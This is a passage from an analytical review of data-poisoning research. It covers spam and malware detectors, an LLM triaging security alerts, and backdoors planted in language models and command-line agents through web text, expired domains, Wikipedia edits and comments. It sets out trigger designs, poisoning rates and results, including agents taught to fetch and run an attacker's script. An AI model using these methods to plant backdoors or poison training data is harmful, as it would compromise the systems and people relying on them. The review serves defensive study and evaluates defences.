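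The attacker supplied 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text, because the attack messages were enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words and other text fragments as the whole original training set. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this and left open the possibility that somebody would inspect the training data and remove such messages.

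A narrower attack, aimed at a single message, would be harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who sends a customer spam containing words likely to appear in a rival's bid, so that the customer's filter will block the bid. They tested this on 20 legitimate messages, each time adding 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

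These attacks succeeded against real software in the laboratory. They show that a filter of this type could be poisoned with few resources in 2008, but they are weak evidence about Gmail, which combined several methods and served far more users. Nelson and colleagues foresaw the approach that Gmail's spammers took, noting that an attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate might mount a more powerful attack and put spam in the inbox.

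They also tried two defences. The simpler one adjusted the score threshold for spam to offset the general rise in scores. It stopped the filter from classing legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the messages. The other defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it causes too many extra mistakes on a set of test messages. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

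Like the accuracy tests discussed earlier, the second defence missed attacks on a single target because the target was not among the test messages. Bursztein recommends requiring a new classifier to pass a test on a fixed "golden" set of known attacks and normal mail before release. This test has the same gap if the set contains nothing like the campaign a spammer is reporting as "not spam". He also recommends running the old and new classifiers on the same live traffic and comparing their verdicts. This comparison is more likely to expose a change that affects only that campaign, if the campaign has already begun.

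## Laboratory attacks on malware detectors and alert triage

Nobody outside the companies could see what, if anything, a trained model learned from the attackers' material in the antivirus and Gmail cases, and MITRE's entry on the 2020 ransomware variants contains no measurements. Laboratory experiments fill part of this gap because researchers train the detector themselves and can measure it before and after poisoning. They have made malware detectors pass malicious files and block harmless ones, often by poisoning 1% or less of the training data. However, the detectors in these experiments were much simpler than commercial products.

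Most of these detectors examine a file without running it. Software reduces the file to a list of numbers, called features, that describe properties such as its size and the outside functions it uses, and a trained classifier scores the list. An attacker needs features that mislead the classifier and a program that still works. The second requirement is often harder to meet, because a list of numbers that would fool the classifier may not correspond to any working file.

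Early attacks had to poison a large share of the data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes one in which researchers targeted a program that groups malware by behaviour. When crafted samples made up 5% of the data, the program's 40 groups collapsed into one. In another attack, poisoning 15% of the data created a backdoor that hid more than 80% of the chosen malware.

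### Backdoors carried by harmless files

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, tested clean-label backdoors, in which correctly labelled harmless files carry the trigger into the training data. They say a security company needs tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless software is so varied that it is especially hard to cover, so companies accept files from anyone.

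The trigger is a combination of feature values that the detector learns to associate with harmless software and the attacker later adds to malware. Severi and colleagues chose it using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature pushed a model towards one verdict or the other. One version of the attack picks influential features and gives them values that are rare or only weakly related to whether a file is malicious, so that few other training files weaken the association. A stealthier version uses values that many real harmless files already share, so that the poisoned files resemble them.

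The main test used EMBER, a public collection of data on 1.1 million Windows programs. The researchers trained a detector built from decision trees on 600,000 of them, half malicious, and described each program by 2,351 features. They then poisoned 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training data. When the trigger could be any eight features set to any values, the poisoned detector caught fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried it, while the clean detector had caught them all. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network was more resistant, but it caught only about 5% of the malicious files when the trigger used 32 features.

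Working files allow much less freedom. Most EMBER features are scrambled summaries of a file's contents that an attacker cannot easily steer, and others change together. The researchers' editing tool could set only 17 of the 2,351 independently. The attack became weaker as they took away the attacker's advantages:

| Attacker's position (1% of training data poisoned, tree-based detector) | Triggered malware still caught |
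|---|---|
| Can set any feature and knows the model and its data | under 3% |
| Can set 17 features and can only query the model | 45% |
| Can set 17 features, knows the model, and uses the stealthier trigger | 83% |
| Can set 17 features, has no access to the model and a fifth of its data, and uses the stealthier trigger | about 89% |

The attacker in the last row could evade detection more often by supplying more files. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the share of malware carrying the trigger that the detector caught fell by about 40%.

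Severi and colleagues also ran the edited files in a closed test environment to check that they worked. Harmless programs kept their harmless label wherever the tool inserted the trigger. Malware kept its malicious function in only 61% to 66% of cases, which would inconvenience attackers but hardly stop them, since they can test their malware before releasing it. The attack also worked on other kinds of file. A PDF malware detector caught 21% of malicious files with the trigger at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and an Android detector caught 43% at a rate of 2%.

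The researchers then tried three ways of filtering poisoned files out of the training data. The best was an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for unusual data points. When the trigger used rare or ambiguous values, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files, but also 11,000 to 15,000 genuine harmless files. Against the stealthier trigger, it removed only 204 of the 6,000 from the tree-based detector's training data. Severi and colleagues stress how hard this trigger is to detect, but the detector still caught 83% of the malware carrying it. An attacker limited to real files had to give up either effectiveness or stealth. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines this trade-off by studying the choice of values separately from the choice of features.

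The filter's success also depended on the assumption that the defender knew the attacker would use the most important features. The researchers therefore ran the filter on only 32 features. When they ran it on all 2,351, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

### Protecting only the attacker's own malware

A backdoor of this kind would protect any criminal who learned the trigger. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned that malware authors have little incentive to protect anyone else's work, and that a narrower backdoor would be harder to find. They first showed that a defence called MNTD could often find the older kind. MNTD inspects the finished model instead of its training data. The defender trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, then trains another model to distinguish the two groups by their outputs.

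MNTD reached an AUC of 0.919 against the stealthier attack by Severi and colleagues at a poisoning rate of 4%. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The new attack exploits the features that malware from one author tends to share. An algorithm searches for a trigger that makes the detector pass malware with those features but doesn't work in other malware. It alternates between adjusting the trigger and retraining a local copy of the poisoned detector. As before, the attacker then puts the trigger into harmless apps, which keep their correct labels.

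Yang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on a small neural network that detects malware, using 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They poisoned about 100 apps, a rate of 0.1%. In tests that each protected one of ten malware families, between 74% and 98% of the protected family's samples got through when they carried the trigger. The backdoor was meant to work only for the protected family, but between 9% and 66% of other malware carrying the trigger also got through, depending on the family protected. The poisoned detectors performed about as well as the clean one on ordinary apps. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean detector.

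MNTD performed close to chance against these backdoors, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.55 for the three families tested, compared with 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor in the same detector. Three other defences also failed.

In the main test, the attacker had the full training data and knew the detector's design. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, success rates for the same three families were 95%, 75% and 49%. The researchers also built the trigger from code found in real harmless apps, which often added unwanted features. Success rates were then 93%, 79% and 92%, so the limits of real software weakened this attack less than they had weakened the one on Windows programs.

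A company would probably have seen older samples of the attacker's malware. When Yang and colleagues put about two-thirds of a family's samples into the training data with the correct label, at least 88% of the family's triggered malware still evaded detection. They split the apps at random rather than by date so that changes in malware over time wouldn't confound the result. The training and test apps therefore came from the same period, and the experiment doesn't show whether a trigger would still work on malware the attacker writes a year later.

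### Getting antivirus engines to supply the wrong labels

Neither of these attacks changes the antivirus engines' labels. Lan and colleagues instead made engines mislabel harmless Android apps, much as somebody did with Windows files in 2012 and 2013. They hid a piece of known malware, in one case 22 bytes long, in the folder where an app keeps images and layouts. The file does nothing there, but engines detect it and flag the whole app. The research detectors do not extract features from that folder, so the app enters the training data with harmless features and a malware label.

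The researchers tested the labelling step on real products. They uploaded 160 doctored apps to VirusTotal, and an average of 13 of the 62 engines flagged each one, with no app escaping detection. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that had been unpacked and repacked without added malware, and no engine flagged any of them. This is strong evidence that an outsider can obtain false labels. To avoid polluting data that others use, the researchers only simulated the next step, by changing the labels in their own collection of about 40,000 apps and training detectors on it.

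One aim was to make the detectors worse overall. The researchers set each detector's threshold to allow one false alarm per 1,000 harmless apps, then mislabelled 328 apps, or 1% of the training data. The share of malware caught by the best detector, which used decision trees, fell from 85.2% to 83.9%. A neural network's share fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop is hard to interpret. The paper's abstract describes denial of service "with as little as 1% poisoned samples", which overstates the effect on most of the detectors. With 10% of the training data mislabelled, the neural network was clearly worse, catching 6% of malware, while the tree-based detector still caught 77%.

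The other aim was to make a detector block one particular app, which took far fewer samples. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok and added five slightly altered copies, labelled as malware, to the training data (0.015% of the total). At a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, four of the five detectors flagged the genuine TikTok in every run, and the fifth in 80% of runs.

At the stricter threshold of 0.1%, one detector never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 altered copies in its training data, and the tree-based detector needed 500 before it flagged it in every run. Two others still flagged it in 80% to 90% of runs after five copies. A security company has good reason to choose the stricter threshold because it produces fewer false alarms. The copies existed only as lists of features, so nobody built the apps or got an engine to flag them.

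The researchers tried a defence that discards a training example when its label disagrees with those of the most similar examples. It did little against the TikTok attack at the looser threshold, because the poisoned copies resembled one another and all had the same false label. It also weakened clean detectors. One that caught 59% of malware at the stricter threshold without the defence caught only 12% with it.

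A simpler protection might work better for well-known software. Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep lists of trusted signatures. This could protect the genuine TikTok whatever the classifier had learned, though small developers might not be listed.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps retraining

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) modelled a company that trains a malware detector and retrains it as new files arrive. The attacker took real malicious Windows programs and added material from harmless ones, such as entries in the list of functions a program imports. The attacker did not have the company's detector, so the researchers tested the modified programs on a substitute trained on public data. They used a reduced set of 12,500 files.

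The most damaging samples had only two added imports and made up 2.85% of the training data. After retraining, the detector caught 86.0% of malware, down from 94.7%. But its false alarm rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, because the threshold for calling a file malicious had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. The AUC hardly changed, remaining 0.992 when rounded, so the detector could still rank malicious files above harmless ones about as well as before. A company that noticed the missed malware could probably catch much of it by lowering the threshold. More heavily disguised samples did less harm, even though they made up 5% to 7% of the training data.

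This damage appeared only when the poisoned samples had the wrong label, and performance stayed stable when the labels were correct. The researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves, so the result shows what would happen if the company's labelling failed but gives little evidence of how often that would happen.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured how mislabelled training data affects malware detectors. They trained 99 detectors on each of two datasets, varying the share of disguised malware in the training data from 0.1% to 20% and the share of that malware labelled harmless from none to all. In their most striking result, disguised malware made up 0.5% of the training data and was all labelled harmless. The share of disguised malware that escaped detection rose from 26.1% to 92.8%, while the F1 score on ordinary files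 stayed at 0.996.

That result comes from a dataset with only 17 malware families and many similar samples. Košťál and Jureček think the detector had overfitted, learning the peculiarities of those samples instead of what malware has in common. Its unpoisoned version caught only 28% of the malware in their other dataset. On that more varied dataset, 72.9% of disguised malware already escaped a clean detector, so poisoning could raise the escape rate by much less. The jump from 26% to 93% is therefore a poor guide to what half a percent of poison would do to a commercial detector.

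When at least 90% of the disguised samples in the same study were correctly labelled, adding them to the training data generally improved the detector, because it learned to recognise the disguises. When a fifth were wrongly labelled, the detector still improved on the varied dataset but missed clearly more disguised malware on the other. An attacker who sends a company large amounts of disguised malware, but only occasionally gets it mislabelled, may therefore help the company's detector catch it. Most leading antivirus products in the study resisted the disguises fairly well, so labels based on their verdicts might often be right.

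Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter that let a file into the training data only if three models, each looking at different features, agreed on it. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily disguised samples, although one of the three models alone stopped 94.2%. The full filter also held back 15.5% of legitimate data. They cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. If the filter held back 15.5% of those, a company would have to examine about 87,000 files a day by other means or leave them out.

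### A language model that dismisses one user's alerts

Security teams also use machine learning to decide which of a detector's alerts an analyst should review. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical team that protects critical infrastructure and sorts its alerts with a language model run on its own computers. The team switches to a fine-tuned version of the model because it scores better on a security benchmark, but whoever fine-tuned it has trained it to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

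To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, to label alerts as benign or malicious. The alerts were artificial and very simple, each giving a user's name and a line of text, for example that a suspicious program was running. The clean dataset had 1,000 alerts, 150 of them malicious. The researchers then wrote 200 malicious alerts about Alice and labelled them all benign. They added 100 of these to the clean dataset, about 9% of the combined training data, and kept the other 100 for the test.

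| | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Llama 3.1: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

The poisoned models may have called every alert benign, rather than learning what Karlsen and Eilertsen call "a perfect, reliable backdoor". In the clean data, 85% of alerts were benign, so a model that called everything benign would score about 85%. The original Qwen3 never dismissed an alert about Alice and scored 17.3%. If it called every alert malicious, then 17.3% of the validation set was malicious, and a model that called every alert benign would score 82.7%, exactly as both poisoned models did. This doesn't prove that the poisoned models had stopped telling alerts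 apart, but ruling it out would require a separate result for malicious alerts about other users, which Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report. The distinction matters because a team would soon notice a model that dismissed every alert.

The poisoned models also scored lower than the clean fine-tuned ones. They outscored only the models without fine-tuning, so an attacker who hoped to attract users through benchmark scores would need a poisoned model that scored higher.

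The danger is still plausible, because fine-tuning can teach a model to treat a name as a sign of harmlessness. But a user name is a relatively easy trigger to find. A security team has a list of its users and could test each name by putting it into alerts known to be malicious, whereas nobody has a list of every possible trigger in a Windows file. The attacker would also have to work through Alice's account. Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that real alerts are far more varied than theirs and describe the study as an early investigation.

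### What a commercial product adds

A security product usually combines a classifier with signatures, file-reputation checks and monitoring of running programs. None of these studies poisoned a whole product. Severi and colleagues scanned their edited files with two commercial antivirus engines, but only to confirm that the harmless ones kept their label, and they left the study of detectors that also monitor running programs to future work. Malware with a trigger still behaves like malware, so a backdoor in the first classifier would not by itself prevent later checks from detecting it. The backdoor could still be valuable to an attacker because companies often use a classifier to decide which files need closer inspection, and a file that it confidently passes may never reach an analyst.

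In newer work, attacks still had some effect when the attacker had only a tenth or a fifth of the training data, or relied on a substitute model. But these attackers generally knew which features the detector used, or had a close approximation, and a company can keep its features secret. Severi and colleagues list this knowledge as a limitation. Two of them worked on the study at the security company FireEye, which makes their account of how vendors collect files more credible, but they too experimented on public data.

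The size of a company's collection may be a larger obstacle. To poison one percent of 100 million files, an attacker would have to upload a million harmless programs with the same odd feature, which would risk drawing attention. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned samples mattered for language models, but results from the two dataset sizes in the label-spoofing study suggest that the proportion matters more for a malware detector's overall accuracy. Eighty mislabelled apps in a training set of 800 lowered the tree-based detector's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, although results at that size varied widely, while 328 in a set of some 32,000 lowered it by about one point. The attack on TikTok needed only five samples in the larger set, so size may protect a detector's overall accuracy much better than it protects a single app. Lan and colleagues do not assume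 that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on public samples. Their attack targets other detectors that treat antivirus verdicts as the truth.

No study tested human analysts. Dolejš and colleagues built a filter that can pass doubtful files to people, but nobody reviewed any in the experiment. An analyst might see at once that a harmless app contained a stray piece of malware, or might be too busy to open it. In the triage scenario, the attacker bypasses the analysts because the model dismisses the alerts before anyone reads them.

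Frequent retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to add samples, but new data might also weaken a backdoor planted earlier. Dolejš and colleagues come closest to the real process because they include an incoming supply of files and a filter, but they retrained only once and name repeated poisoning as future work. Companies may also use drift detectors, which look for signs that malware has changed since the classifier was trained. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against these tools, so an attack's success against a classifier alone doesn't show that it would beat a system that has both. A more convincing experiment would retrain a full product on dated files for several months and test whether the attacker's newest malware still got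 through.

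## Poisoning the web text that language models learn from

Most companies' custom models start from a language model that another developer pretrained on web text, and the company usually can't see what that text contained. If an attacker planted text there, its effects come with the pretrained model, even if the company's own data is clean.

Poisoning web text works only if the attacker gets text into the training data, the model learns from it, and the effect survives the developer's post-training. Researchers have carried out or simulated each step, but only in laboratories.

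### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already write to the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could gain that access cheaply. Large image collections such as LAION-400M, which pairs about 400 million images with captions, were published as lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the images separately. Some addresses were on expired domains, and anyone who bought one could replace its images for everyone who downloaded the collection afterwards. The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost $60 a year.

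Researchers bought expired domains that had hosted images in ten collections, and logged the requests without serving any altered images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a local test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the trained model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They also searched two collections for domains that had changed both their owner and their images, and found only a speculator showing advertisements.

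Wikipedia was vulnerable through its twice-monthly snapshots of the English edition, which developers use as training data. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit permanently. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes).

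Six of the ten image collections later adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. Carlini and his co-authors also supplied a patch for the most popular download tool and notified Wikipedia. But three large collections that appeared after the paper's first release still had no fingerprints. Strict checks also reject images that the rightful owner has only resized.

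### The 250-document study

Access to training text is of little use if the attacker has to poison an enormous amount of it. Earlier experiments had poisoned a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs grows with the size of the training set.

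The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio considered efficient for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and ran each setup three times.

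Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. An attacker might use this to stop a model from working on certain web pages, but the researchers chose it mainly because they could measure it without post-training. They gave each model 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

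The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models were no more resistant than the smallest ones, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The charts in Anthropic's account of the study show the backdoor appearing after a model had seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Halving or doubling the clean text for a model of the same size made little difference.

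The poisoned share of the largest training set was tiny:

13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens of training text

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the attack had needed the smallest model's rate of 0.0035% at every size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents. (The average of 1,680 tokens is higher than the recipe for the documents suggests, probably because the models split the random text into more pieces than the program that generated it.)

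In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The attack required more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

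They then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor worked almost every time at first but slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The test covered little more than 1% of the length of Pythia's full pretraining, so a backdoor planted early in pretraining and never reinforced would face far more clean text.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests in general but answer them when the trigger was present. Increasing the ordinary instruction data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. Without the trigger,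 the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests and scored similarly to a clean model on standard tests.

In the Llama experiment, the number of clean refusals always equalled the number of poisoned answers, so the extra data consisted of harmless instructions. The result therefore shows that unrelated material does not dilute the attack. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company added many more refusals, particularly ones containing odd strings like the trigger.

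These successes were in a laboratory, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The pretraining backdoors made models write gibberish or German, behaviours that are easy to teach and do little harm. None of the pretrained models went through realistic post-training, so the study could not show whether the backdoors would persist in a finished assistant. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and argues that access to training data was already the main limit on attackers.

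### Planted comments that mostly wore off

Two studies in 2026 tested how post-training affects poison introduced during pretraining. In the first, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) also estimated how often a comment left on a web page would end up in a training set. Such comments are a more ordinary way into the data than expired domains.

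They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies and ran the pages through the software that developers use to extract and filter text. The planted comments survived extraction on 71.9% of the pages with comment sections, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore

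0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300, provided that every comment was posted and never removed. The estimate leaves out the moderators and bot protection that real sites have.

Graf and colleagues compare these numbers with the 250 documents in the earlier study, but the comparison favours the attacker because the comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the earlier documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf's team tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Comments may therefore be better suited to spreading opinions than to planting that kind of backdoor.

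The researchers then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model.

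The researchers next fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The largest model's preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. This reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3, and the remaining difference could be chance because the test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The attack worked on pretrained models in the laboratory but nearly failed on the larger assistants.

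### Command-line agents that kept the backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported a more worrying result in October in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which studied agents that carry out a user's request by typing commands on the user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time, so a model that had learned one fixed command could do many kinds of damage.

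The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they poisoned at most 0.1%. They then turned each model into an agent in three stages, using only clean data. The model first learned from examples of good answers, then from comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks that a program could check.

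They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which stood in for the name of a targeted company. An employee's ordinary request could contain such a path, so the attacker would not need to send the agent anything.

They also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents imitated conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others simply stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. The second kind worked much better:

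| Largest model (4 billion parameters), after all post-training | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poison states the rule in prose | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| Poison imitates conversations | 3.2% | 0.0% |

These figures are the share of requests on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of only about 8% per attempt. The measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and whose trigger appears in many employees' requests, but it is not the chance that a single request will compromise a computer.

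Post-training did little to remove the stronger backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The backdoor had seldom worked immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean training taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. Larger models were more vulnerable. The success rate for the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

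The controls leave little doubt that poisoning caused the models to issue the command. Clean models never issued it, even with the trigger present, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. A company could still stop the attack by restricting which commands an agent may run, because the agent has to issue the command before the attack can do any harm.

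The main results used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which amounted to 100 million tokens in roughly 500,000 documents. The researchers tested smaller doses only with the rare string, and trained one model at each dose. Success fell from 20.0% to 0.8% when they reduced the rate to 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The team attributes the higher success at the lower rate to random variation between runs. The smallest dose, 0.0005%, was 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens in all, and it left only a weak backdoor in the finished agent. In the earlier study, 250 documents containing slightly less text in total were enough to make a pretrained model produce gibberish reliably.

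### Why the two results differ

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | General preference for one company | One fixed command |
| Trigger | None | File path or rare string |
| Parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Largest dose | 0.1% (52 million tokens in the largest model) | 0.1% (100 million tokens) |
| Variety of poison | 40 questions and answers, repeated | About 500,000 different documents |
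| Clean post-training | Examples of chat and safe behaviour | Examples, comparisons, then trial and error on command-line tasks |

Neither the dose of poison nor model size explains much of the difference on its own. Both teams poisoned up to 0.1% of the tokens, and their model sizes overlap. Within that overlap, Hu's larger models were much more vulnerable than the smaller ones, while Graf's models kept only a few percentage points of bias. Graf and colleagues also gave their larger models more poison, because they increased the training text while keeping the poisoning rate constant.

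The attack's aim and trigger probably matter more. A planted preference for Boeing has to influence answers in general, and chat training changes how a model answers almost everything. A backdoor is less exposed to that training, because clean examples that never include the trigger don't show the model another way to respond to it.

The form of the poison may matter just as much. Graf's planted comments were questions and answers, similar to the imitated conversations in Hu's study, which also mostly failed. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily replaces a learned pattern of reply but does not correct a rule the model has learned as a fact. A lack of variety could also explain Graf's result. To reach the highest dose in the largest model, Graf's team must have repeated each of its 40 examples more than ten thousand times, whereas Hu's documents covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles.

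An experiment that changed one of these factors at a time would settle more than a comparison between two teams' work. For instance, a researcher could write half a million varied documents stating that Boeing is better than Airbus, train a model on them, and then apply Hu's post-training. The two studies so far show that clean post-training removes some poison and leaves some in place, so a company can't assume that a developer's careful post-training has made a model safe.

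### When the number matters and when the rate does

Theory suggests that the 250-document result does not extend to every kind of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's general quality declines as the poisoning rate rises. They did not study backdoors. In their own pretraining runs, the increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

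damage ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. For general damage of this kind, the rate is the natural measure, as it seemed to be for the overall accuracy of malware detectors.

To explain the exponent *a*, the researchers analysed a much simpler model that learns many separate features, each from its own examples. They assumed that training limits the influence of extreme examples at the best possible threshold. The answer then depends on how much clean data there is for each feature:

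- with scarce data, damage is proportional to *ε*^(*q*/(*q* + 2));
- with ample data, damage is proportional to *ε*^(2 − 2/*q*).

Here *q* describes how quickly extreme values become rare in the data. If *q* is 2, the exponent is 0.5 when data is scarce and 1 when it is ample, so cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. Ample data gives every feature many clean examples, which dilute the poison. When data is scarce, most features are unaffected, but a single poisoned example can badly distort the feature it affects.

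The same model helps explain when the absolute number of poisoned examples matters. With *D* training examples and *P* features, the average number of poisoned examples per feature is *εD*/*P*, where *εD* is the total number of poisoned examples. How far they shift a feature depends on how many clean examples of that feature there are. A backdoor attacker can put all the poison into one feature, the trigger, and choose a trigger that clean text never contains, so adding billions of clean documents does not dilute the poison. Halder and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it fits what Souly's team found.

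It also fits the results for planted comments before post-training. Graf's 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.1% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% were both trained on between 2.6 and 2.9 million poisoned tokens. Their preference for the attacker's choice rose by 18.6 and 17.6 percentage points, although the rates differed tenfold. With a tenth as many poisoned tokens, the increases were 9.5 and 11.1 points. Most web pages don't compare Boeing with Airbus, so even a large training set may contain little to outweigh the planted claims. But the models also differed in size, and a larger model may learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

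Hu's experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the training set was always 100 billion tokens and the number of poisoned documents fell in proportion to the poisoning rate. Putting the smallest number of poisoned documents Hu used into a training set ten times as large would test this directly for agents.

A second theory paper from September 2026, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), offers a reason why so little poison is enough to backdoor modern networks. It compares a model that can only reweight fixed features with one that can learn a new feature for the trigger. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as much of the data, the trigger must change the input ten times as much to work on the first model, but only about three times as much on the second, because the second learns to detect the trigger. Simulations based on three sets of images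 showed the same pattern.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the 250-document result, but it explains only part of that result. In their model, the attacker still needs a stronger trigger as the poisoning rate falls. The rate fell by a factor of about 22 between Souly's smallest and largest models, which would require a trigger roughly twice as strong, yet the same trigger worked in both. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it includes the rate of poisoning but not the number of poisoned documents. Seddik and Seddik leave training on a finite number of examples to future work.

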